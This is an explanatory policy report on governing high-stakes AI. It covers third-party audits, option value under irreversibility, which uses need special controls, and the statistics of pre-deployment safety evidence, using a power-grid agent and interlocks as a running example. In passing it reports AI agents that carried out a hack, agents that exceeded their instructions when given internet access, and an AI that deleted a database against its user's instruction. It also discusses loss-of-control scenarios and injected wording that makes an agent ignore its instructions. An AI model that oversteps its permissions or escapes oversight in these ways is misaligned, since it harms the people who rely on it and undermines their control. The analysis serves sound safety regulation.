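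The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version that passed its first chamber, has the developer choose and pay the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor may see unredacted documents, but the developer can restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises. State officials can obtain the audit report, but the developer may redact it first, which might prevent them from checking the auditor's reasoning.

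OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill. TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that it would have private firms make highly subjective safety judgments without clear national standards, according to PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Regulation Requiring Yearly LLM Audits*. In *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, Bramwell (2026) doubted that the profession the law describes exists yet.

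Virginia has only ordered a study, which was due on 1 November 2026 (Virginia General Assembly, *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts*, 2026). The Transparency Coalition, which campaigned for such laws, expects legislators there to consider a licensing bill in early 2027 (*These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*).

The states will have very few auditors to draw on. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on independent safety evaluation of frontier AI. They estimate that METR, one of the best-known private evaluators, has 21 to 50 staff and that Apollo Research has 15 to 20.

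Small evaluators can also become dependent on the companies they examine. Stan (2026) reports in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face hack used $400,000 worth of tokens, and that OpenAI, whose agents had carried out the hack, supplied the credits. An evaluator that needs a company's credits and wants access to its next model has two reasons to avoid offending it, though this doesn't show that METR went easy on OpenAI.

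### Laboratories on the government's payroll

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026) proposes assessors that take no money from developers. The proposal would change the classified testing process that the president ordered in June. Under that process, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the standard for "covered frontier models" and decides which models meet it. Participating developers then give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to selected partners. Mingyan Liu, who wrote the proposal, objects that nobody outside the process can catch the NSA's mistakes.

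Liu wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research centres as assessors. Universities and non-profits run these centres under long-term government contracts. Candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, which have secure buildings, technical staff and experience in AI and cybersecurity. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers for funding. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

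This arrangement would remove the financial pressure that Boeing's representatives worked under, and no developer could shop around for an easier assessor. But the Defense Department would appoint the centres, and the NSA is part of that department, so a centre that challenged the NSA would be challenging part of its own sponsor. Outsiders also couldn't judge the quality of classified work. The centres would be better placed to correct technical errors than to resist political pressure. They would still have to show that they can draw out a frontier model's full ability.

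### Can public bodies keep up?

Supporters of private assessment argue that public bodies may never match private expertise or speed. Ball doubts that a central regulator could adapt quickly enough. Brundage and colleagues point out that agencies cannot match private salaries or easily keep specialists, and conclude that private auditors should work under public oversight. Private assessment is fairly compared with the regulators that governments actually have. The FAA could not have checked every part of the 737 MAX with 47 people, and a rule requiring it to try might have led to worse checks or very long delays.

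Private testing can also operate on a large scale. Brundage and colleagues note that the safety mark of UL, an independent testing organisation, appears on 22 billion products a year. Growing demand and legal requirements helped create the product-testing industry, and mandatory audits might help create a similar one for AI. But product testers had decades to develop their methods, and the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is still notoriously hard to build AI evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend.

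The supporters are probably right about speed, and right that most governments will never have enough specialists to test everything. Their argument is weaker if it assumes that private assessors already know more than governments do. METR and Apollo together have at most about 70 staff, while AISI has more than 100 technical experts. Most private expertise is inside the AI companies, and small non-profits, like governments, struggle to match the salaries there. The argument is stronger in the United States, where the public testing centre is tiny, than in Britain.

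### Checking the checkers

A government that delegates checking to outside assessors needs fewer experts of its own, but it still needs some. The energy regulator would need a few people, perhaps from a shared hub, who could pick an assessor's report at random, obtain the agent from the control room and rerun the most important test. Few companies are large enough to fall under the Illinois law, so a small state team could repeat part of every audit each year if it had access to the models. Brundage and colleagues recommend a permanent "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of American listed companies.

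Who chooses the auditor matters as much as how the auditor is paid. Illinois and California ban fees that depend on the result, but a developer can still drop a strict auditor the following year. A regulator could instead assign auditors and pay them from a levy on the industry. Brundage and colleagues list this and payment by insurers among several options, but recommend none because there is little evidence on how well they work. Assigning auditors would remove one route to regulatory capture, since an auditor would no longer need to please the company to keep the work.

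Assessors also need the right to arrive unannounced, examine the system in use and compare it with the company's records. The government must be able to do without any single assessor. If only two firms can test grid agents, suspending one would halve the country's testing capacity, and both firms would know that the government was unlikely to do it.

Some checks should stay with the regulator, especially where a mistake would be irreversible. The energy regulator could let a private assessor review the agent's routine switching and the seller's paperwork. But it should send its own engineer to test the interlock that protects repair crews, because withdrawing an assessor's licence after a faulty test would not undo the harm to a crew.

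## Which uses of AI call for special controls because failure cannot be undone?

A regulator that reserves its own engineers for the checks it cannot delegate has to decide which uses of AI warrant their time. The size of the possible loss is one guide, but two equally large failures can call for different treatment if people can recover from only one of them. Economists explained why in the 1970s, using examples about land.

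### The value of keeping a choice open

Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a planned ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. The planner doesn't know how much future Parisians will value the forest. Henry proved that if the planner estimates the forest's average value and builds if the road is worth more, they will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are indifferent to risk. Arrow and Fisher (1974) made a closely related argument in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*.

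A planner who preserves a forest can still build a road through it after learning that nobody values the forest, but a planner who builds the road cannot undo it after learning that the forest was precious. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, models this choice over two periods. Let θ be what the planner will learn before the second period, and let B(0,θ) and B(1,θ) be the benefits in that period of preserving the forest and of having built the road. A planner who waits can choose the better option once θ is known, so the expected benefit is E[max{B(0,θ), B(1,θ)}]. A planner who settles everything in advance can only choose the option that is better on average, with an expected benefit of max{E[B(0,θ)], E[B(1,θ)]}. The first expected benefit is never smaller than the second, and the difference between them is the option value.

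Fisher stresses that waiting has this value only if the planner learns something in the meantime. The argument is simplest when the choice is all or nothing. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that it holds more widely than economists generally recognise, but can fail when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods.

### A worked example

Suppose a sound AI system yields a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. There is a 5% chance that the system is flawed, in which case it yields no benefit and causes a loss of 300. Deploying it now has an expected value of 0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 300 = 4. A permanent ban has a value of 0, so a regulator choosing between the two would approve the system.

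If the regulator waits one period for a perfect check, it gives up the first period's benefit but avoids the loss. Waiting is worth 0.95 × 10 = 9.5, which is 5.5 more than the better immediate decision. OECD's *Quasi-option value* calls this difference the quasi-option value.

Now suppose people could repair the damage from a flaw for 20. Deploying now would be worth 0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 20 = 18, and waiting would still be worth 9.5, so the delay would waste almost half the system's value.

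This result might only reflect the gap between 20 and 300, so suppose instead that a flawed system does 150 of damage in each period it runs. If nobody can withdraw it, the damage totals 300 and waiting is still better. If the operator can switch it off after the first period, the expected loss falls from 15 to 7.5, and deploying now is worth 11.5, which is better than waiting. The decision changes because the operator can act on discovering the flaw, which is equally likely and does the same damage per period in both cases.

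Real checks miss some flaws. If a check catches a share *d* of them, delay gives up 9.5 in benefits and removes 15*d* from the expected loss. Waiting is then worth 9.5 − 15(1 − *d*), which exceeds the 4 from deploying immediately only if *d* is more than about 0.63. With a check that catches half of all flaws, waiting is worth only 2. Delay is therefore worthwhile only if the regulator can detect enough flaws. A regulator that orders a year's pause but has nobody to test the system gives up a year of benefits and then faces the same decision, knowing no more than before.

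The answer also depends on the 5% chance of a flaw, and nobody would know that chance for a new AI system. If it were 2%, deploying now would be worth 13.6 and even a perfect check would be worth only 9.8.

The model leaves out false alarms. If the check also rejects a fifth of sound systems, the benefit of waiting falls from 9.5 to 7.6, and the check must catch 76% of flaws to justify the delay. The model also ignores the cost of the check and treats the waiting period as safe, although people may die during it because the system is not yet in use. Finally, it measures every harm on one scale. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, distinguishes option value from the idea that some losses, such as the extinction of a species, are distinctive in kind. He means that a sum of money misdescribes these losses, not that they are infinitely bad. The death of a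 repair crew is a loss of this sort. Assigning it a value of 300 is a moral judgment, which a regulator should make openly.

### When only real use reveals the flaw

The example assumes that a regulator can find flaws before anyone uses the system. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) makes a similar assumption in a model of a whole economy, where society learns about the danger over time, regardless of how many sectors have adopted AI. The paper finds that adoption should start slowly and speed up once a disaster looks unlikely. A technology that improves faster may need to be adopted more slowly, because the damage it could do grows with its abilities. A single rule for all sectors generally does not produce the best outcome, but keeping AI out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen may help.

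Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes that harms come to light only through real use, and that wider use reveals them sooner. A regulator therefore learns nothing about them during a pause. If society can reverse the adoption of AI, wide adoption can be justified even when the expected result in the first period is a net loss, because people learn about the harms. If adoption is irreversible, there is again reason for caution, though some early use may still be worthwhile.

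These economists disagree mainly about *d*, the share of flaws that a regulator can find without deploying the system, and that share probably varies widely between uses. For example, an engineer can test an interlock on a bench, but it may only be possible to learn how a grid agent behaves in a rare kind of storm during such a storm.

A small trial is often a good compromise between deploying and waiting. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how firms adopt AI, treats it as a third option. In the worked example, suppose the operator runs the system at a tenth of full scale in the first period, a flaw then causes a loss of 30, and the trial always reveals the flaw. The trial is worth 0.95 × 11 − 0.05 × 30 = 8.95, almost as much as waiting for a perfect check. But if a flaw causes the full loss of 300 even at that scale, the trial is worth −4.55. The grid operator can limit the damage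 by trying its agent in one suburb. A developer can't do the same with a model that helps people make pathogens, because one successful user is enough to cause the full loss.

A regulator can also turn a trial into a cap on how far a company may scale up a technology in each period, revising the cap as evidence arrives. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) prove that such a cap gives the best worst-case result for a regulator that doesn't know what the company is learning or how far the company's interests differ from the public's. The regulator can therefore set a sensible limit while knowing less than the company, but it still needs to measure how widely the company has deployed the technology and to judge its own evidence well. For the grid agent, the cap might be a few dozen minor circuits in the first three months, rising if the logs show no problems.

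### Criteria for choosing uses

The argument so far suggests several questions about a proposed use. How bad is the worst plausible failure, and can people repair or compensate for it? Does the harm happen faster than someone can notice and intervene? Does it spread to other places or to every copy of the same software?

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed his theory of "normal accidents" after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. In The Montreal Review's *Normal Accidents*, he describes such an accident as one where everyone tries very hard to be safe, but two or more failures interact unexpectedly and set off a cascade. Perrow blames two properties of the system, complexity and tight coupling. AHRQ's *Normal Accidents*, a page from the US healthcare research agency, explains that a system is complex in Perrow's sense when no single operator can immediately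 foresee the consequences of an action. It is tightly coupled when a process, once started, must finish within a certain time, which leaves little chance to stop and think.

Perrow's *Normal Accidents* sorts industries by how complex they are and how tightly their parts are coupled. Nuclear plants are complex and tightly coupled. An assembly line is linear, so a failure in the middle does not interact unexpectedly with others. Universities are complex but loosely coupled, so a mistake in one department seldom brings down the rest. Perrow concluded that society should abandon some systems because no amount of care would make them safe enough. Other researchers, who studied air traffic control and aircraft carriers, replied that well-run organisations can operate complex, tightly coupled systems for long periods without catastrophe.

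Perrow's theory of normal accidents excludes even Chernobyl and Fukushima, since he thought that people could have prevented both. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that anyone who applies the theory to an AI deployment has to explain which parts interact and how. Calling a power grid "complex" doesn't establish that an AI agent makes it more dangerous. An example of a specific interaction to examine is an agent reacting to a tripped line faster than engineers can follow, while a second agent at a neighbouring company reacts to the first one's switching.

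The table applies the criteria to six uses. The entries are rough judgments about typical deployments, and a particular product could differ.

| Use | Worst plausible harm | Can people recover? | Speed | Spread | Coupling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching circuits on a power grid | Deaths; a regional blackout | Power returns, but the dead do not | Seconds | Neighbouring networks | Tight |
| Helping to design a pathogen | Mass death | Hardly, once it circulates | Weeks or months | Worldwide | Loose before release, tight afterwards |
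| Launching nuclear weapons | Mass death | No | Minutes | Possibly worldwide | Tight |
| Setting drug doses in hospitals | Deaths of patients | Often, if staff notice in time | Minutes to days | Every hospital with the software | Tight |
| Building the next AI models | Very uncertain, possibly extreme | Not if a dangerous model gets out | Days to months | Every product built on the model | Tighter as people do less of the work |
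| Deciding welfare claims | Severe hardship | Mostly, through back payments | Weeks | Every claimant | Loose |

Severity and recoverability should decide whether a use needs special controls at all. Speed, spread and coupling then help to choose the control. Adding up scores across the columns would be a mistake, because software that prices online advertisements would score high on speed, spread and coupling even though its failures mostly cost money. A human veto is of little use against harm that takes seconds, so the power grid needs interlocks. Where every hospital runs the same software, the regulator can require staged updates, so that a bad version reaches only a few hospitals at first. Where coupling is tight, engineers can add slack, such as enough spare capacity on power lines that a wrong switching command does not overload any of them.

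On these criteria, pathogen design and nuclear launch clearly need special controls. Grid switching needs them only for certain commands. Welfare decisions mostly need a quick appeal and prompt repayment, although back payment cannot undo an eviction. Building new AI models is the hardest to classify because people disagree so much about the worst case.

### Context, affordances and permissions

After choosing which uses to control, a regulator still has to write the controls. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) summarises a framework for this from a longer report by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025). They observe that researchers don't agree on which abilities would let an AI system escape human control, or at what level those abilities become dangerous, so they focus on what people can decide when they deploy a system.

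A system's deployment context combines what it is for with where it runs. Stix and colleagues compare a military AI that only transcribes archived documents with one that works in a targeting system. Only the second is in a high-stakes context. They call a context high-stakes if a malfunction would probably cause severe harm and features such as complexity or a lack of time make that harm likely to cascade, a point for which they cite Perrow. A malfunction need not be more likely in such a context.

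A system's affordances are the things it can reach, such as the internet, an email account or the controls of a circuit breaker, and its permissions are what it may do with them. A system that can reach a social media site might have permission to read posts but not to publish them. Stix and colleagues recommend that officials ask, for each affordance, whether the task requires it and what the worst action it makes possible would be. For permissions, they recommend the "principle of least privilege", an old rule in computer security that a program should get only the authority its task needs. They also advise preparing for future systems that persuade users to grant them more of both.

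In the grid case, the agent works in the control room of a regional network. It needs to read line loads and the register of repair work, but it has no obvious need for email or the open internet. It might be allowed to switch minor circuits on its own but only to propose any other action.

The difference between what an agent can do (its affordances) and what it is allowed to do (its permissions) matters most when only instructions enforce the permissions. An agent that can operate every breaker but is told not to touch most of them is safe only as long as it obeys. In AISI's tests in the summer of 2026, some agents that could reach the open internet exceeded their instructions. For irreversible actions, it is therefore better to remove the affordance or to enforce the permission with equipment the agent cannot alter, such as an interlock.

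Stix and colleagues also rank failures by severity and by persistence, or how hard the harm is to interrupt once it has begun. Mild failures that people can easily contain count as "deviation", as when an AI system deleted a whole database after its user had told it not to change anything. "Bounded" loss of control is very damaging and expensive to stop, but people can eventually stop it. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and means human extinction. The team searched 130 publications for scenarios specific enough to place on this scale and found 12, of which eight were bounded and four strict.

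Their initial list of high-stakes contexts consists of critical infrastructure, the military and AI research. It is a reasonable start, but the evidence behind it is thin. The entries for infrastructure and the military each rest on two imagined scenarios rather than on investigated accidents. Medicine is missing, perhaps because fatal dosing errors are less dramatic than an AI taking over a power grid.

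### Red lines

Some people want a few uses of AI prohibited regardless of any safety evidence. Stix and colleagues would prohibit direct AI control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits or safeguards. The worked example shows how such a position can make sense. If the loss from a flaw were 30,000 instead of 300, a check would have to catch about 99.4% of flaws before using the system was any better than never using it. A regulator with no prospect of such a check can prohibit a use that has only a modest benefit without reviewing each case.

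The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* has a much longer list. It records a closed discussion in London in December 2025 among 76 experts from 16 countries, including people from governments and AI companies. The proposals attracted notable support but not full consensus. They fall into seven areas:

- manipulation and the safety of children
- loss of control over AI
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
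- offensive hacking
- autonomous control of critical infrastructure
- lethal autonomous weapons and military escalation
- human rights and justice

Some of the proposed lines match the criteria closely, such as the bans on autonomous nuclear launch and on help with biological weapons. Others have a different basis. Participants wanted to stop AI from deciding criminal sentences or separating children from their parents. Those decisions can do permanent harm, but human judges make them too. The stronger reason for the ban is that people are entitled to a human decision they can challenge, which would hold even if every mistake were reversible. Mixing the two kinds of argument in one list makes it harder to say what evidence would justify moving a line. The EU AI Act also lists high-risk uses, but it allows them on conditions.

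The infrastructure proposal would let AI recommend actions but never carry them out without human intervention. This is too strict for the grid agent because it would forbid even harmless switching in a quiet suburb on its own, and too weak because it would allow a disastrous command if a tired engineer approved it. Participants saw this weakness in the military case, noting that it would always be difficult to verify whether a human was merely "rubber-stamping" the machine's decision. Restricting only specific commands, such as those the interlock blocks, would be narrower and far easier to inspect.

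### Vague boundaries and slow harms

All of these schemes depend on what counts as "irreversible". Sunstein points out that in one sense every loss is irreversible, even an afternoon spent playing tennis, because time runs only one way. The OECD adds that irreversibility comes in degrees. A new forest may grow where farmers cleared an old one, though with different wildlife. Participants in The Future Society's discussion had similar trouble drawing a line for AI that improves itself. AI already helps to build its successors, so any limit on how much it may contribute will look arbitrary.

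Vague boundaries for the category are tolerable if the central cases are clear, as the release of a pathogen is. They cause more trouble when a company can choose whether the controls apply by changing how it describes its product, as the seller of an AI agent for power grids might. A regulator can limit this by basing the rules on what the system can access and do, which an engineer can check, rather than on the seller's description.

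Slow harms are harder to deal with. A tutoring system might weaken pupils' ability to work alone a little each term, with no single failure for an inspector to find. Acemoglu and Lensman use schools as their example of irreversible adoption, because it may be impossible to remove language models from secondary education even after everyone can see that they harm learning. Participants in London worried that companies' demands for measurable proof would delay action on such harms indefinitely. Loss of control may also be what Stix and colleagues call a "creeping problem", where nobody can say when control was lost.

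The tutor would rank low on the criteria above because any harm it does is slow and never takes the form of a dramatic accident. Limits on individual actions wouldn't help, since each lesson may be harmless. It might help to keep the tutor out of some schools as a comparison group, measure pupils over several years and cap the rate of adoption until the results arrive. A cap like the one Koh and Sanguanmoo propose suits this case well, because their model allows for side effects that appear only after enough time has passed, however widely people use the technology.

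### The cost of saying no

Withholding a useful system also does harm, some of it permanent. Suppose the grid agent would prevent a blackout that kills 20 people in a heatwave. If the regulator delays it and the blackout happens, those deaths are as irreversible as the death of a repair crew. The OECD makes a similar point about climate policy, where waiting for better science avoids spending that a government could not recover but allows warming that nobody can reverse. In such cases option value does not automatically favour delay. The regulator has to compare two irreversible losses, and it will tend to give more weight to deaths that follow an approval, because nobody can name the people who died for lack of one.

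Strict limits also become harder to defend as AI improves. Stix and colleagues accept that their framework makes AI systems less useful, and they expect growing economic and military pressure to give systems more access. At the London meeting, participants thought some governments would resist strict limits on AI in infrastructure for fear of falling behind. A regulator will find its limits easier to keep if they cover only a few dangerous actions, so that the system stays useful for everything else. The interlock, for example, hardly hinders the grid operator, because nobody has a good reason to energise a line while people are working on it.

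### Agents that cross from one use to another

A list of dangerous uses works best when each product has one use, but a general-purpose agent might both answer email and reorganise a maintenance schedule. Suppose a grid operator buys an office assistant that no regulator would consider high-stakes, and an employee gives it a password to fetch some figures from the control room. The deployment context has changed, although nobody decided to change it and no official was told.

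If asked to declare such changes, careful companies would comply, but others might not. Attaching the control to the thing that needs protection is probably more reliable. If the breakers accept commands only from approved software, the office assistant can't operate them, whatever password it has and whatever its seller intended. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) supports this approach, since it concludes that AI systems in closed or weakly connected settings probably pose less severe risks. Laboratories that make DNA to order could likewise screen every request for dangerous sequences, whether a person or an AI agent placed it.

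This moves much of the work from AI developers to the owners of grids, laboratories and hospitals, who may object to paying for someone else's technology. It also fails where there is nothing to lock, as when a model explains how to make a pathogen. The model's contribution to the harm is complete once the user reads the answer, so the only places to intervene are the model itself and the materials the user would have to buy.

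## How much evidence of safety can be had before deployment?

Locks don't cover every danger, so the energy regulator will also want evidence that the grid agent rarely makes a dangerous mistake. Suppose the seller reports 30,000 simulated switching commands, none of which closed a circuit while a repair crew was working on it. Whether that is enough depends on how rare such a mistake has to be.

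### What a clean record can show

Let p be the chance that the agent makes a dangerous mistake on any one command. If the commands are independent, the chance of n commands in a row without such a mistake is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. The regulator can rule out any p that would make such a run less than 5% likely. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, this rules out any p above about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. After 30,000 commands without a dangerous mistake, the 95% upper bound on p is about 1 in 10,000.

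Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons of the rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* because some were reporting series of operations without a single death. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a death cannot rule out a death rate of 3%. The agent may be much safer than the bound suggests, but the test can't show this. If the agent makes one mistake in the 30,000 commands, the bound rises to about 1 in 6,300.

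The regulator also has to estimate how much harm a given failure rate would cause. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of the US Food and Drug Administration, which considers how likely a medical device is to malfunction, how likely the malfunction is to hurt the patient and how many patients are exposed. If the grid agent issues 200 commands a day, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 means it would try to energise a line under repair about once every 50 days. Ruling out a failure rate above one in a million would take 3 million commands without a failure, or 41 years of switching. A simulator could run them much faster, but the result would then depend on how accurately the simulator represents the grid.

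### Cars and aircraft

In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015.

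Less serious harm is easier to measure because it is more common. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, about 4 million miles without a reported injury would be enough for the same comparison.

Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, passed a million miles with nobody behind the wheel in January 2023, according to its *First Million Rider-Only Miles* (2023). Quartz (2026) reported that by March 2026 it had passed 220 million, with 94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injury than human drivers on the same routes. Waymo has reported driving more than 4 million miles a week, and at that pace 275 million miles takes about 16 months. This is strong evidence, but Waymo could collect it only by putting driverless cars on public roads.

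The evidence is thinner for any single city. Waymo (2026) estimated that a typical driver covering its 5.4 million miles in Atlanta would have been in about 1.2 crashes causing serious or fatal injury. Such a driver would have had about a 30% chance of being in none, so even a record of no such crashes would be weak evidence of Waymo's safety in Atlanta.

Aviation has a much stricter target of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets it takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of testing on one aircraft. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers an even stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight. Ten copies of a system that just met this target would run for about 114,000 years, on average, before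 one of them failed.

The target of one failure in a billion hours is reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini point out in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that a system meeting it would still have about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. An aircraft may have many such systems.

Finding and fixing faults doesn't solve the problem. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from one command and control system, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, but the expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Testers find the common faults first, which leaves the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

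### Why clean tests count for less with AI

These calculations assume that neither the system nor the way people use it changes, as Strigini wrote of Kalra and Paddock's argument in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. They also assume that each trial is a fresh sample of real conditions. If the seller of the grid agent ran 300 situations 100 times each, it has 30,000 results but only 300 situations. The bound on the risk that the agent will meet a situation it can't handle is therefore 1 in 100. If all 300 situations came from mild spring days, the test provides little evidence of how the agent would perform in a storm.

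*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) partly addresses the shortage of trials. Its method estimates how likely each test query is to draw out a harmful behaviour, then extrapolates from the riskiest queries to the far larger number a model would receive in use. A developer can therefore forecast failures too rare to appear in the test. But the forecast depends on the test queries resembling future ones, an assumption that is hoped, but not shown, to be true for many kinds of risk.

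Attackers choose their inputs deliberately. Suppose one document in ten million contains wording that makes the agent ignore its instructions. Ordinary testing would almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who found the wording could send it every day.

Each update restarts the count of failure-free operation. Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to regain high confidence after a fix except to run the software for a long time without a failure, because the fix may have introduced a worse fault. Retraining an AI model to correct one mistake can also change its behaviour elsewhere. If the provider updates the grid agent every three months, each version issues about 18,000 commands, so a clean record in real use cannot support a bound below 1 in 6,000 for the current version. Results from earlier versions still provide some evidence about the current one, but nobody knows how much.

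Engineers often make up for unreliable parts by adding more of them. If two checkers each miss one dangerous command in 1,000, and they fail independently, both will miss only one in a million. Software failures are rarely independent. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict.

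Copies of one AI model are even worse. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found an average correlation of about 0.68 between the forecasting errors of copies of the same model. N forecasters whose errors have correlation ρ are equivalent to N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones, so ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4. A market of ten copies was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single copy.

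Buying the second checker from another company may not help much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) warns that such figures depend on the baseline, since two unrelated models will both fail on hard questions. That matters less to a grid operator than to someone studying why models agree, because a second checker that fails on the same difficult night as the first is no use, whatever the reason. Forecasting questions are very different from switching commands, though, so the operator would have to measure the correlation on its own network.

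### Numerical targets

Other dangerous industries have official figures for acceptable risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) is the source for the aviation and British nuclear figures below, and *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* (Behrens and Özcan) is the source for the American nuclear ones. The last row concerns IEC 61508, an international standard for safety equipment that relies on programmable electronics. It covers most industries apart from avionics and medical equipment, according to *Functional Safety of Software-Based Critical Systems* (Ladkin, 2011).

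| Field | What the target covers | Target |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | Failures that prevent safe flight and landing | Below 1 in a billion per flight-hour |
| US nuclear power | Damage to the reactor core | Below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year |
| US nuclear power | A large release of radioactivity | Below 1 in a million per reactor-year |
| UK nuclear power | Risk of death | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year; broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |
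| Industrial control | Failure of a continuously running safety function | Below 1 in 100,000 hours at the lowest level |

A company can test to the lowest industrial level with 300,000 failure-free hours, which 100 machines can provide in about four months. Testing cannot reach the aviation target, and the aviation guidelines that Littlewood and Strigini discuss set no numerical requirement for software errors because no available method could verify one. Certifiers relied instead on good engineering practice, which Littlewood and Strigini considered insufficient. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 strongly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level but recognises that extreme reliability is hard to demonstrate that way.

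Under British nuclear guidelines, an operator could not assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, however confident its makers were. An operator that needed a lower risk had to achieve it with separate protection. This looks like the best precedent for AI, because the regulator doesn't have to judge a claim that nobody can prove.

AI developers rarely set targets of this kind. They mostly use capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards, as Ziosi and colleagues explain. A threshold may show that a harm is possible without showing how likely it is. Many developers also look at marginal risk, the risk that a new model adds to some baseline. If the baseline is the previous model or a competitor's, every release can look acceptable while the total risk keeps rising. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025)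 scored one developer's framework 0% on whether it states its risk tolerance in numbers.

Some laws specify severity but not probability. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) cites California's SB 53, which defines catastrophic risk by events that cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. An official can't determine from those figures whether a 1% chance of such an event would be acceptable.

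Jackson and colleagues compare two ways to fill this gap. The first, from Murray and colleagues, breaks a scenario, such as a cyberattack, into steps. Experts estimate how often attackers will try, how likely each step is to succeed, how much damage would follow and how much a model with a given test score would change each figure. A computer then samples repeatedly from those estimates to produce a range for the yearly damage. The second method maps the causes of a harm, and the defences against it, as a network of linked probabilities. It calculates the chance that the risk crosses a set limit, which could trigger a pause or an audit.

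Both methods rely heavily on expert judgment, because there is little history to learn from. The inputs also affect one another. Ten inputs form 45 pairs, and most current models assume that the two inputs in each pair are unrelated. A regulator would need a statistician to spot such assumptions and someone who knows how real attackers behave to question the estimates. The models are probably more useful for finding the step where a safeguard would help most than for showing that a risk is below one in a million.

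### Limits that hold whatever the AI does

With a physical limit in place, tests can support a much stronger safety claim than tests of the agent alone. Suppose the grid agent tries to energise a line under repair at most once in 10,000 commands, and the interlock fails to block at most one in 10,000 such attempts. If the two fail independently, a dangerous command gets through at most once in 100 million commands. Proving that by testing them together would take 300 million commands without a failure. Testing them separately takes 30,000 failure-free trials each, and a bench rig that operates the interlock every ten seconds would finish its trials in three and a half days.

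Independence is much easier to defend here than between two AI models, but an electrical engineer still has to check it, with an AI specialist to identify what else the agent could reach. The interlock must not read its list of repair crews from a database the agent can edit, and it shouldn't share a power supply that fails in the same storms that confuse the agent. Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, go further and pair a highly reliable channel with a different second one in a way that doesn't require measuring how their failures are related.

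### A small safety case

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Behrens and Özcan explain that British nuclear operators submit one to their regulator to show that any further reduction in risk would cost far more than it was worth. The operators must update it regularly, especially after significant changes to the plant.

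The grid operator might claim in its safety case that the agent is very unlikely to kill a member of a repair crew during a year of switching 40 minor circuits. That claim depends on four others.

| Claim | Evidence | Who can judge it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent rarely tries to energise a line under repair | 30,000 clean simulated commands | A specialist in testing AI agents |
| The interlock blocks any such attempt | 30,000 clean bench operations; wiring drawings | An electrical engineer |
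| Crews register before they start work | A year of work records, checked against vehicle logs | Someone who has worked in a control room |
| The agent cannot operate any other circuit | Deliberate attempts to make it do so | A security specialist |

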